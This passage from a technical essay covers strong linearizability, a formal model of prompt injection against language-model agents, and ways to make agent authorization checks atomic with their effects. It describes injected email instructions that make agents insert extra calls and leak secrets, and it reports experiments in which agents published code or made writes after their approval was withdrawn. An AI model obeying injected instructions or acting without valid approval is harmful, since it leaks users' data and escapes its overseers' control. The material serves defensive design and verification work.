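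Now suppose R consists of three bits, A[0], A[1] and A[2], and its value is the position of the lowest bit that is 1. To write v, a process sets A[v] to 1 and then clears the lower bits. To read, a process goes up from A[0] until it finds a 1, then goes back down in case a lower bit has changed, and returns the lowest position where it found a 1. This method is linearizable. The scheduler arranges the steps as follows:

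1. The bits are 0, 1, 0. The reader finds 0 in A[0] and 1 in A[1], and pauses.
2. The writer writes 2, so the bits become 0, 0, 1.
3. The writer flips the coin. If it gives 0, the writer sets A[0] to 1. If it gives 2, the bits end up as they were.
4. The reader goes back down to A[0]. It returns 0 if the coin gave 0, and otherwise 1.

The average is now 1/2. Each run is linearizable, since a read that returns 0 can come after both writes and a read that returns 1 can come before both. But the coin determines which of these happened, even though the first write was already complete before the flip. The scheduler doesn't need the coin's result, because it runs the processes in the same order either way.

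In a second example, Golab and colleagues use a *snapshot*, an operation that reads several variables as if at one moment. When the snapshot is a single step, a scheduler that can't act between a coin flip and the same process's next shared step can't bring the average sum of the values read below 0, and even a scheduler that can act right after the flip can only bring it down to −1. With a well-known linearizable implementation of the snapshot, the first scheduler can bring the average down to −2.

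### Strong linearizability

Golab and colleagues define *strong linearizability* to prevent this. It requires a rule L that gives every run, finished or not, a line of operations as above. If run α is the beginning of run β, then L(α) must also be the beginning of L(β). So as a run continues, new operations may join only at the end of the line.

The three-bit variable has no such rule. The write of 2 is complete just before the coin flip, so it must be in the line by then. If the read is already ahead of that write, the read has to return 1, which is wrong if the coin gives 0. If it isn't, the read can never return 1, which is wrong if the coin gives 2.

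Golab and colleagues prove that replacing a one-step component with a strongly linearizable one gives no advantage to a scheduler that sees every coin flip immediately. In general, no weaker condition guarantees this. They also prove that no equally general condition exists for a scheduler that can't act between a coin flip and the next shared step.

Attiya and Enea extend the result from probabilities to secrecy, using a stack that three threads share. The first thread pushes 0, then the second pushes 1, and each later removes the top item. After both pushes, the third thread pushes 2 and then reads a secret bit. If the stack's operations are single steps, no scheduler can make the item the first thread removes always match the secret. Any removal before the third thread pushes 2 happens before the secret is read, and no removal after that push can return 0.

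In one linearizable stack, however, a removal first reads how much of an array is in use, then searches downwards from there. The scheduler lets both removals do this read before the 2 arrives, then pauses them. Once the secret is known, whichever removal continues first gets the 1 and the other gets the 0, so the scheduler can always give the first thread an item equal to the secret.

To exclude such cases, Attiya and Enea require that for every scheduler of a program with the real component, some scheduler of the same program with the abstract component produces exactly the same set of observable runs. They prove, for finite runs, that every hyperproperty of the program then still holds after the replacement. They also prove that this condition is equivalent to the existence of a *forward simulation*, which matches each small step of the real component with zero or more steps of the abstract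 one, without depending on what happens later. If the abstract component's operations are single steps, the condition is the same as strong linearizability.

A developer can often get a forward simulation by naming a fixed line of code at which each operation takes effect. For a gate that does its whole check and update under one lock, this is the line that reads the total. If no forward simulation to a one-step model exists, the developer can choose a finer model. For snapshots, Attiya and Enea suggest a model that takes several instantaneous snapshots and returns any one of them. A proof about this model already covers a scheduler that makes its choice late.

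### When strong linearizability is impossible

*Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, Castañeda and Enea, 2025) shows that strong linearizability is often impossible for code that never blocks. An implementation is *lock-free* if some operation always finishes as long as processes keep taking steps, and *wait-free* if every process finishes each of its operations in a finite number of its own steps. A lock-free, strongly linearizable queue cannot be built using only reads, writes, swaps and similar instructions, even with stacks added. With three or more processes, reads and writes alone are not enough to build a wait-free, strongly linearizable counter or snapshot.

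The simplest of the proofs uses commuting steps again. Three processes each add their own number to a queue, and a fourth then removes one item. Under strong linearizability, the item the fourth process will get is settled as soon as any addition finishes. So there must be a last moment when the result is still open and two processes are each about to take a step that would settle it differently. But the permitted instructions either commute or overwrite each other, so the remaining processes can't always detect which step came first. The fourth process would therefore return the same item in both cases, which contradicts the assumption.

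Compare-and-swap is enough to build a strongly linearizable version of any component, and a lock avoids the problem by making processes wait, so the results are no great obstacle for a spending gate. They matter more to a developer who replaces a lock with faster code and still relies on an old proof about probabilities or secrets.

*Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (Attiya, Enea and Welch, 2021) offers a partial remedy. Many operations begin with a phase that only collects information. An operation can repeat this phase and pick one of the results at random, so a scheduler that manipulates one repetition may not affect the outcome. The paper's example program terminates with probability at least 1/2 when each operation on its shared variables is a single step, but with a common linearizable implementation, a scheduler can keep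 it running forever. If the implementation runs the information-collecting phase twice, the program terminates with probability at least 1/8.

### An agent proof about pairs of runs

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves secrecy results for language-model agents. A *prompt injection* is an instruction, hidden in content such as an email, that an agent reads and follows as if it came from the user. In Dongol's model, a trusted planner fixes a plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The real agent carries out this plan, but injections can make it insert extra calls. A *reference agent* has the same plan and the same monitor, but never obeys an injection.

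Two runs with different secrets *leak* those secrets if the attacker sends the same content in both but observes something different. The real agent is *relatively secure* if the reference agent can also leak every pair of secrets that the real agent leaks, possibly in response to different content. For example, if the plan sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, the definition allows an injection to obtain the calendar, but not a password reset code that the plan never sends. Relative security is a hyperproperty because it compares runs with each other.

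In Dongol's large composite step, the agent makes a request, the monitor decides and updates its state, the call takes place if allowed, and the agent learns whether it was allowed. A budget monitor checks and reduces the budget in the same decision. When the agent reads an email, a single step includes permitting the read, withdrawing any tools the agent may no longer use, and adding the email to the model's context.

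The model does not include concurrency. Dongol states that the monitor decides one request at a time and that a runtime with parallel calls has to present them in some order. In the model, this is the order of the plan's steps and the injected calls. The paper does not cover multi-agent systems, side channels or probabilistic guarantees.

Any order of the calls is acceptable for a safety property, but for secrecy it also matters what determines the order. Suppose the budget allows one message. The plan sends "done", and an injection makes the model send "hello" at about the same time. Neither message contains a secret. Dongol's model assumes that the language model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so the same message goes out whatever the secret is. But suppose the runtime starts both calls together, and the planned one first has to load a private file. If the file is large,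 "hello" reaches the monitor first and uses up the budget, and if it is small, "done" does. The attacker learns something about the file's size from which message goes out, whereas the reference agent sends "done" in both cases.

Dongol excludes language models that use a secret to determine when to obey, but here a race between two calls has the same effect. A strongly linearizable monitor wouldn't help, because the secret influences the order of the calls before either one arrives.

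Dongol's main positive result depends less on the order of calls. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, a *fence* permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Every plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages, provided that each injection is a single call and the model obeys injections on a fixed schedule. A developer could probably split the reading step safely by withdrawing the tools before delivering the email. "The tool is withdrawn" is then a stable condition, so the monitor refuses injected calls in whatever order they arrive. If the email arrives first, an injected call can get through before the withdrawal.

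Other examples in the paper involve approvals. If the user approves the next message regardless of its contents, an injected call can use the approval before the planned reply does and send private data. The monitor can prevent this by requiring approval of the exact text. If an injection then tells the agent to send a private value that differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks the call and the planned reply goes out as usual. If the value matches the approved reply, the injected call sends the reply one step early and uses up the approval.

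An attacker who sees only the messages can't distinguish these cases, but one who also sees when each step happens learns whether the private value equals the reply. Dongol proves that the agent is relatively secure against the first attacker (if the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever) and not against the second. The second result doesn't measure real delays, because an assignment in memory and a web request each count as one step.

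The proof assistant Isabelle checked all of these results, including verdicts on 25 example agents. It can't check whether a particular runtime passes requests to the monitor one at a time, so whoever deploys the agent has to establish that separately.

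## How to make the check and the effect one step in a running system

A developer who relies on a proof with one large step has to make the running system behave as if that step were real. The reduction argument did this with a lock, which works well when the budget total and the program that changes it are in the same place. It is harder when an approval is in one service, the total in another and the money in a bank. Four methods cover most cases:

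| Method | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lock from check to effect | Everyone who can change the facts takes the same lock | Others wait until the effect is complete |
| Transaction containing both | The facts and the effect are in one database | Conflicting transactions wait or start again |
| Conditional write | The service can compare a version and write in one step, and the version changes with every relevant fact | Writers with an old version have to read and decide again |
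| Expiring single-use grant | The service can use up the grant in the same step as the effect | A withdrawn approval may still work until the grant expires |

### Locks and transactions

A lock protects a fact only if every person and program that can change the fact also uses the lock. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with a service that needs an approval to add entries to a record. With the lock, an attempt to withdraw the approval between the check and the write had to wait until after the write. Without the lock, the approval was withdrawn and the service still added the entry afterward.

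The lock also has to cover the whole interval between the check and the effect. In *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026), four agents cancelled or changed the same orders, pausing to plan between reading an order and writing to it. Locking each call separately led to 4.91 violations per run, barely fewer than the 4.97 without locks, because the agents released the lock while they planned. One lock over the whole task prevented all violations, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders. With 64 agents on different orders, the average wait was 2.4 seconds per task.

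If an agent holds the lock while it plans, planning accounts for most of the time others wait. A gate can let the agent finish planning, then take the lock and reread the facts, so that others wait only for the check and the effect. The gate also needs a rule for crashes, because a crashed program may never release its lock. If a timeout releases the lock, the service must reject late writes from the old holder.

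A transaction is usually simpler if the facts and the effect are in one database. The database handles the waiting, and it undoes unfinished work after a crash. But a transaction covers only the database's own data. If a program calls a bank to make a payment during a transaction that later fails, the database removes the log entry but can't reverse the payment.

Sometimes a developer can move a fact that must be checked into the system where the effect happens. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents publish code by moving a branch in Git, a version control system. A single Git transaction checks the current state of the approval and the old position of the branch, then moves the branch.

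### Conditional writes

Many web services don't offer transactions to outsiders but accept a condition with a write. In HTTP, a request can include an If-Match header with the version the client last saw, and the service makes the change only if that version is still current. Agents don't have to hold a lock while they think, but those with an old version lose their work. When Mohammadi and colleagues used this kind of check with a real language model, it rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight.

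The condition detects only changes that update the version it checks. A ticket's version changes when someone edits the ticket, but not when a manager withdraws approval for an edit, so a request with the right version can still lack approval. A version that changes too often can cause valid requests to be refused. In one of Santos-Grueiro's studies, the policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so a change to a field that the agent had never read caused three or four refusals per model.

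### Single-use grants between services

If one service holds the approval and another makes the change, neither can check and act alone. Santos-Grueiro connects them with a reservation:

1. The approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation. The reservation names the exact effect, the version of the resource, an expiry time and a number for one-time use.
2. The gate sends the reservation with the request.
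3. In one transaction, the resource service checks the reservation, records its number as used and makes the change.

He compared this with simpler methods in 300 runs of a ticket system. Each combination of change and method had the same result every time:

| What happens to the approval | No protection | If-Match on the ticket | Second check just before the write | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
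| Nothing | Write allowed | Write allowed | Write allowed | Write allowed |
| Withdrawn before the last check | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write | Refused | Refused |
| Withdrawn after the last check | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write | Unauthorized write | Refused |
| Replaced by another valid approval | Write allowed | Write allowed | Write allowed | Write allowed |

In these runs, every withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation. A withdrawal after that point has no effect until the reservation expires. In a separate test, the service issued a reservation at time 10, set to expire at 12. Someone withdrew the approval at 11, and the reservation still worked at 12 but not at 13. If a reservation lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the guarantee weakens from "the approval is valid now" to "the approval was valid at most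 τ + 2ε ago", and the policy owner has to accept that.

A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but makes more reservations expire before use. With sixteen workers on separate targets, about 96% of requests succeeded when the lifetime was 100 milliseconds, and almost all succeeded when it was 300. In an earlier setup, all sixteen workers shared one client process and typically took 342 milliseconds to use a reservation, so almost no requests succeeded with a 100-millisecond lifetime.

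Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify a grant that an approver can revoke after it is issued. Use, revocation and expiry each change the grant's status from "issued", and only one of these changes can succeed. If revocation comes first, the service refuses the action. This removes the delay, but whoever revokes the grant has to reach the same record that the service uses. In 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, exactly one attempt succeeded each time. The test used an in-memory store and a harmless effect, so it checked the grant's logic but not its connection to a real payment service.

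### When the service supports none of these

An ordinary mail server accepts a message without checking whether an offer in it is still valid. The gate can lock the offer while it hands over the message, so that the offer can't be withdrawn during the handover. But the gate can't control what happens between the handover and when the customer reads the message. The rule therefore has to be about sending, and a proof shouldn't claim that the offer is still valid when the customer reads it.

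Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, prove a theorem of this limited kind. It states that every governed action has a valid decision at the moment of dispatch, and it assumes that:

- all such actions pass through the gate,
- every relevant change reaches the gate's log in time,
- nobody alters past records or rules, and
- no new log entry can come between the final check and dispatch.

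They replayed 42 scripted cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after they were given. The gate stopped 14 of those 15 actions. It sent the other while the approval was still valid, but the case changed before the outside effect was complete, and the system had to compensate afterwards. They wrote the cases and the rules themselves, so these counts illustrate the design and don't measure how often such failures happen.

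A developer can narrow the remaining gap by holding the message for a few minutes and then checking, which moves the commit point closer to the effect. A stable condition closes the gap completely. For example, if the company promises to honour every offer for a week after sending it, a withdrawal can't make the email wrong during that week.

### Delayed settlement in Atomix

Atomix is a runtime that separates running a tool from *settlement*, the decision to make its effects permanent. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight fails, the email must not go out. Atomix treats three classes of effect differently:

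- *Reversible* effects, such as the reservations, happen immediately. If the task fails, Atomix runs a compensating action, such as a cancellation.
- *Bufferable* effects, such as writes to local files, wait in a private area until settlement.
- *Irreversible* effects, such as the email, wait at the gate. The agent receives a reply that the email is in the queue and goes on working.

When the task has finished its calls, Atomix seals the list of everything it has read or may change. It then needs to know that no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Each transaction T has a number e(T) that gives its place in the order, and each resource r has a counter called its *frontier*. T can settle only if

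frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r on its list.

The *orchestrator*, the program that coordinates the agents, may raise frontier(r) to e only after every transaction on r numbered below e has finished. Atomix also checks whether anything T read has since changed. If so, it aborts T and schedules a retry.

These rules establish order, and a developer can add others, such as a spending limit, as a check just before settlement. In a test with 22 actions that broke such added rules, Atomix settled all of them without the check and none with it. If facts outside Atomix can change between the check and the effect, the service still needs one of the four methods above.

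Mohammadi and colleagues compared ways to handle emails that should not go out because the task had failed or changed. Compensation alone let 400 of 500 through, since nobody can unsend an email. Atomix let none through, and neither did two other methods that needed more code for each tool. But when someone wrongly classed the email as reversible, Atomix let 300 through. All methods delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out.

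Compensation does not preserve an invariant, even when it succeeds. Suppose spending is at its limit of 10, Atomix treats a transfer of 1 as reversible, and the task later fails. Spending rises to 11 before a refund brings it back to 10, which violates the invariant because an invariant has to hold in every state. While spending is at 11, the bank might charge an overdraft fee or another payment might bounce. The refund can also fail. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected failures into the compensating actions, 43 of 600 transactions left effects that were not undone, though Atomix correctly reported all of them.

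A payment under a strict limit should therefore count as irreversible, even if the bank offers refunds. This isn't enough when one task has two irreversible effects on different services, because the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the services can prevent this partial failure. The services have to support a protocol in which each one first guarantees that it can do its part, and then all go ahead or cancel together.

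### Five parts of a justification

The methods so far make a check and an effect one step, but they don't specify what the check should contain. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 published security advisories for the coding and assistant products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script before it ran. In the other twelve, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval window hadn't shown. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so these counts don't show how common the faults are in other products.

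His rule, *commit-time authorization*, requires a complete and current justification for the exact effect at the moment it happens. A justification J = (g, P, O, b, e) has five parts:

- The *grant* g is an approval for this effect that nobody has withdrawn.
- The *premises* P are outside facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of a ticket or the contents of a script.
- The *dependencies* O are things that have to be finished first, such as a review.
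- The *binding* b ties the approval to the request that is about to run, including its target, operation and content.
- The *eligibility* condition e requires that nobody has cancelled or replaced this line of work.

Every policy has to require a grant and a binding. The other parts are optional. Let c be the exact effect, σ the current state, and x the pair (σ, c). With ∧ for "and", the definition is:

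Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

Shape requires each part on the policy's list exactly once. Trusted requires each claim to come from a service with the authority to make it. Coherent requires all the claims to name the same justification. The remaining conditions test the five parts, using the state σ where they depend on it. The effect may go ahead if at least one justification in the set C that accompanies the request is valid:

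CTA(x, C) = there is a J in C such that Valid(x, J).

One expired approval therefore doesn't block an action that another approval fully covers.

### A ticket with two invalid approvals

An example shows why the Coherent condition matters. An agent wants to change the status of ticket 42. A manager gave approval 3 when the ticket was at version 7. Someone then edited the ticket, which brought it to version 8. The manager gave approval 4 for version 8 and later withdrew it, but nobody withdrew approval 3.

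| Justification | Is the approval live? | Does it name the current version? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with its own version | Yes | No, version 7 | No |
| Approval 4 with its own version | No | Yes, version 8 | No |
| Approval 3 with approval 4's version | Yes | Yes | No, because its claims don't belong together |

A gate that checks separately for a live approval and for a claim with the current version finds both. Both are genuine and current, but the manager has no live approval for the ticket as it now stands. The gate needed a single justification that supplies every part, but it showed only that each part is supplied by some justification, possibly a different one for each part.

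Making the check atomic wouldn't help, because all these facts are true at the same moment and there is no race. If the manager restores approval 4, its own justification becomes valid and the change can go ahead.

The Coherent condition depends on accurate records. If a service reuses an identifier, or attaches version 8 to approval 3 without asking the manager, the mixed justification passes. Santos-Grueiro found such mixing only in cases he constructed. Mixing is most likely where an adapter gathers facts from several services and checks them one by one.

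### What enforcement changed

In one implementation, a monitor called CommitGate checks for a valid justification before the request reaches the service. This decision is provisional, so the service either checks again or uses up a reservation in the same step as the effect.

LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause for a person to approve a tool call. When the run resumes, LangChain makes the call without rechecking the relevant facts. Santos-Grueiro changed those facts during the pause. In 23 trajectories with five models, unmodified LangChain made 28 writes without valid approval. A better model could not have prevented these writes, because no model ran between the change and the write. In the matching protected trajectories, CommitGate's adapter blocked all 28.

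The models also produced a conflict on their own by putting two writes to one ticket in the same message. Both writes were approved for version 7 of the ticket, but the first changed the ticket's version. LangChain made the second write in all five cases, and the protected version rejected it.

Another study used OpenHands, a system for coding agents. The agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. In some runs, the owner withdrew approval to publish after the agents had read the approval. With a check on the resource alone, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made all twelve publications for which approval had been withdrawn. With protection they made none of these, and all twelve publications with valid approval went through. In eleven of the twelve protected cases with an unannounced withdrawal, the agents then published to a test environment for which they had separate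 approval, as their instructions allowed. The code passed its tests even in the unauthorized publications, so a benchmark that only tests code would have counted them as successes.

These results follow almost directly from the design, since a service without an approval check can't detect that approval has been withdrawn. They show that the checks work with existing software and still allow valid actions.

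Compared with a simpler program that used the same reservations and atomic writes, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check on average, and less than 1 millisecond to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures therefore exclude the time that reservations and atomic writes would add to an unprotected service. In one desktop run, issuing a reservation alone took a median of 26 milliseconds with the simpler program and 30 with CommitGate.

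### What the 139 theorems prove

Santos-Grueiro checked his model in the proof assistant Lean with 139 theorems, made up of 31 statements from the paper, 20 counterexamples and 88 supporting lemmas. In the main safety theorem, the environment can revoke approvals, change versions and cancel work in any order between the service's steps. If no write bypasses the service and every commit is one step, then for any agent, each recorded effect had a valid justification in the state just before it.

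The proof relies mainly on its definition of a commit as a single step that searches for a valid justification in the current state and applies the effect. Lean therefore assumes that the check and the effect are atomic, and proves what follows from that assumption. One counterexample shows that a service without this atomicity can use an earlier decision after a withdrawal. Another shows that an atomic service still allows a forbidden effect if the policy leaves out a relevant fact.

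The Lean proofs also show that a reservation works only once, only for the effect it names, and at most τ + 2ε after it is issued. The proofs don't connect the model to the Python programs in the experiments. They leave out crashes and policy changes, represent a valid signature as a yes or no, and assume that a resource never returns to an earlier version number. Neither prototype for separate services meets all the conditions of the theorem that ties each approval to the right version. In one prototype, the premise names the version the agent saw, but the theorem needs the version in the approval record.

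One gap between the model and the program is how they handle time. The model counts time in whole ticks, and a reservation is still valid at its expiry tick. The program counts in nanoseconds and accepts a reservation only before its expiry time. Santos-Grueiro states that he has no proof connecting the two.

Part of this gap is easy to close. Let f be any rule that rounds clock readings to ticks without reversing their order. If the program accepts a reservation at time t with expiry τ′, then t < τ′, so f(t) ≤ f(τ′), and the model accepts it too. The program is therefore at least as strict as the model on this point, provided f rounds both times.

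Timing is harder to handle. The model reads the clock and makes the change in one step, but in the running system the database finishes the commit slightly after the program reads the clock. A reservation that expires at noon could pass the check just before noon and take effect a few milliseconds after it. A theorem about the program should either require only the clock reading to come before the expiry time, or allow extra time for the commit, as the car's safety formula did for delayed brakes.

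### A theorem for the budget and its tests

A theorem about the budget can include all of these conditions explicitly. The version below covers charges but not refunds, and it counts each charge on the day the gate reserves money for it. The gate keeps the ledger with two amounts, *spent* and *reserved*, which both start each day at zero.

*Theorem.* If the limit is 10 credits and the following five assumptions hold, the bank's charges on orders reserved that day never total more than 10 credits, whatever the agents request and in whatever order.

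1. *Mediation:* the bank charges the budget only on orders from the gate.
2. *Commit point:* the gate tests spent + reserved + k ≤ 10 and adds k to reserved in one durable step. Only then does it send the order. Each reservation covers one order, and any repeat carries the same key.
3. *Interference:* only the gate's reserve, settle and release operations change spent or reserved, each in one step. Nobody changes the limit during the day.
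4. *Pending effects:* the bank charges each order at most once and never more than k. The gate keeps the reservation until it has a receipt for the full cost, which it settles once, or a statement that the bank hasn't accepted the order.
5. *Clock:* every order has a deadline. The bank accepts an order only if its clock reads earlier than the deadline, and issues a statement of non-acceptance only if its clock reads the deadline or later. It reads the clock and updates or consults its records in one step. The clock never runs backwards.

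Assumptions 2 to 4 give the reservation ledger from the section on late effects, so spent + reserved never exceeds 10. The proof must also show that the bank's charges total at most spent + reserved. By assumptions 1, 2 and 4, each charge has its own reservation of at least the same size until the gate settles it and adds the full cost to spent. Releasing a reservation is safe because, by assumptions 4 and 5, the bank hasn't accepted that order and never will.

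Assumption 5 requires the bank to accept orders only "earlier than" the deadline because a bank that also accepted them at the deadline itself could issue a statement of non-acceptance and then accept the order while its clock still showed the same time. If a bank can't issue such statements, unanswered orders keep their reservations and assumption 5 is unnecessary.

Each assumption needs a test that could prove it wrong:

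| Assumption | Test | Result that disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Try to make a charge directly with every credential that agents, scripts and staff hold, and compare the bank's statement with the gate's orders | A charge without a matching order |
| Commit point | With spent at 9, try to pause two requests for 1 credit between the test and the addition; separately, crash the gate just after it sends an order | Two orders go out, or the ledger has no reservation for an order after the restart |
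| Interference | Run every maintenance job and use every settings page while requests are in progress | Spent, reserved or the limit changes in any other way |
| Pending effects | Drop the bank's reply and let the gate retry; send an order that incurs a fee | Two charges, a charge above k, or a reservation released without the required evidence |
| Clock | Set the bank's test clock to exactly the deadline, obtain a statement of non-acceptance, then deliver the delayed order; repeat after setting the clock back | The bank accepts the order |

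Breaking each assumption on purpose also shows whether the tests can detect the fault. Wu and colleagues explain in their specification of execution grants that, without a check that a grant matches its exact action, a payment can go to a different recipient. Mohammadi and colleagues tried similar changes in Atomix. All 200 trials broke the invariant when the orchestrator raised a frontier too early, but there were only 66 violations in 200 trials when the tools did not declare all the resources they used. A single test run would probably have missed that second fault.
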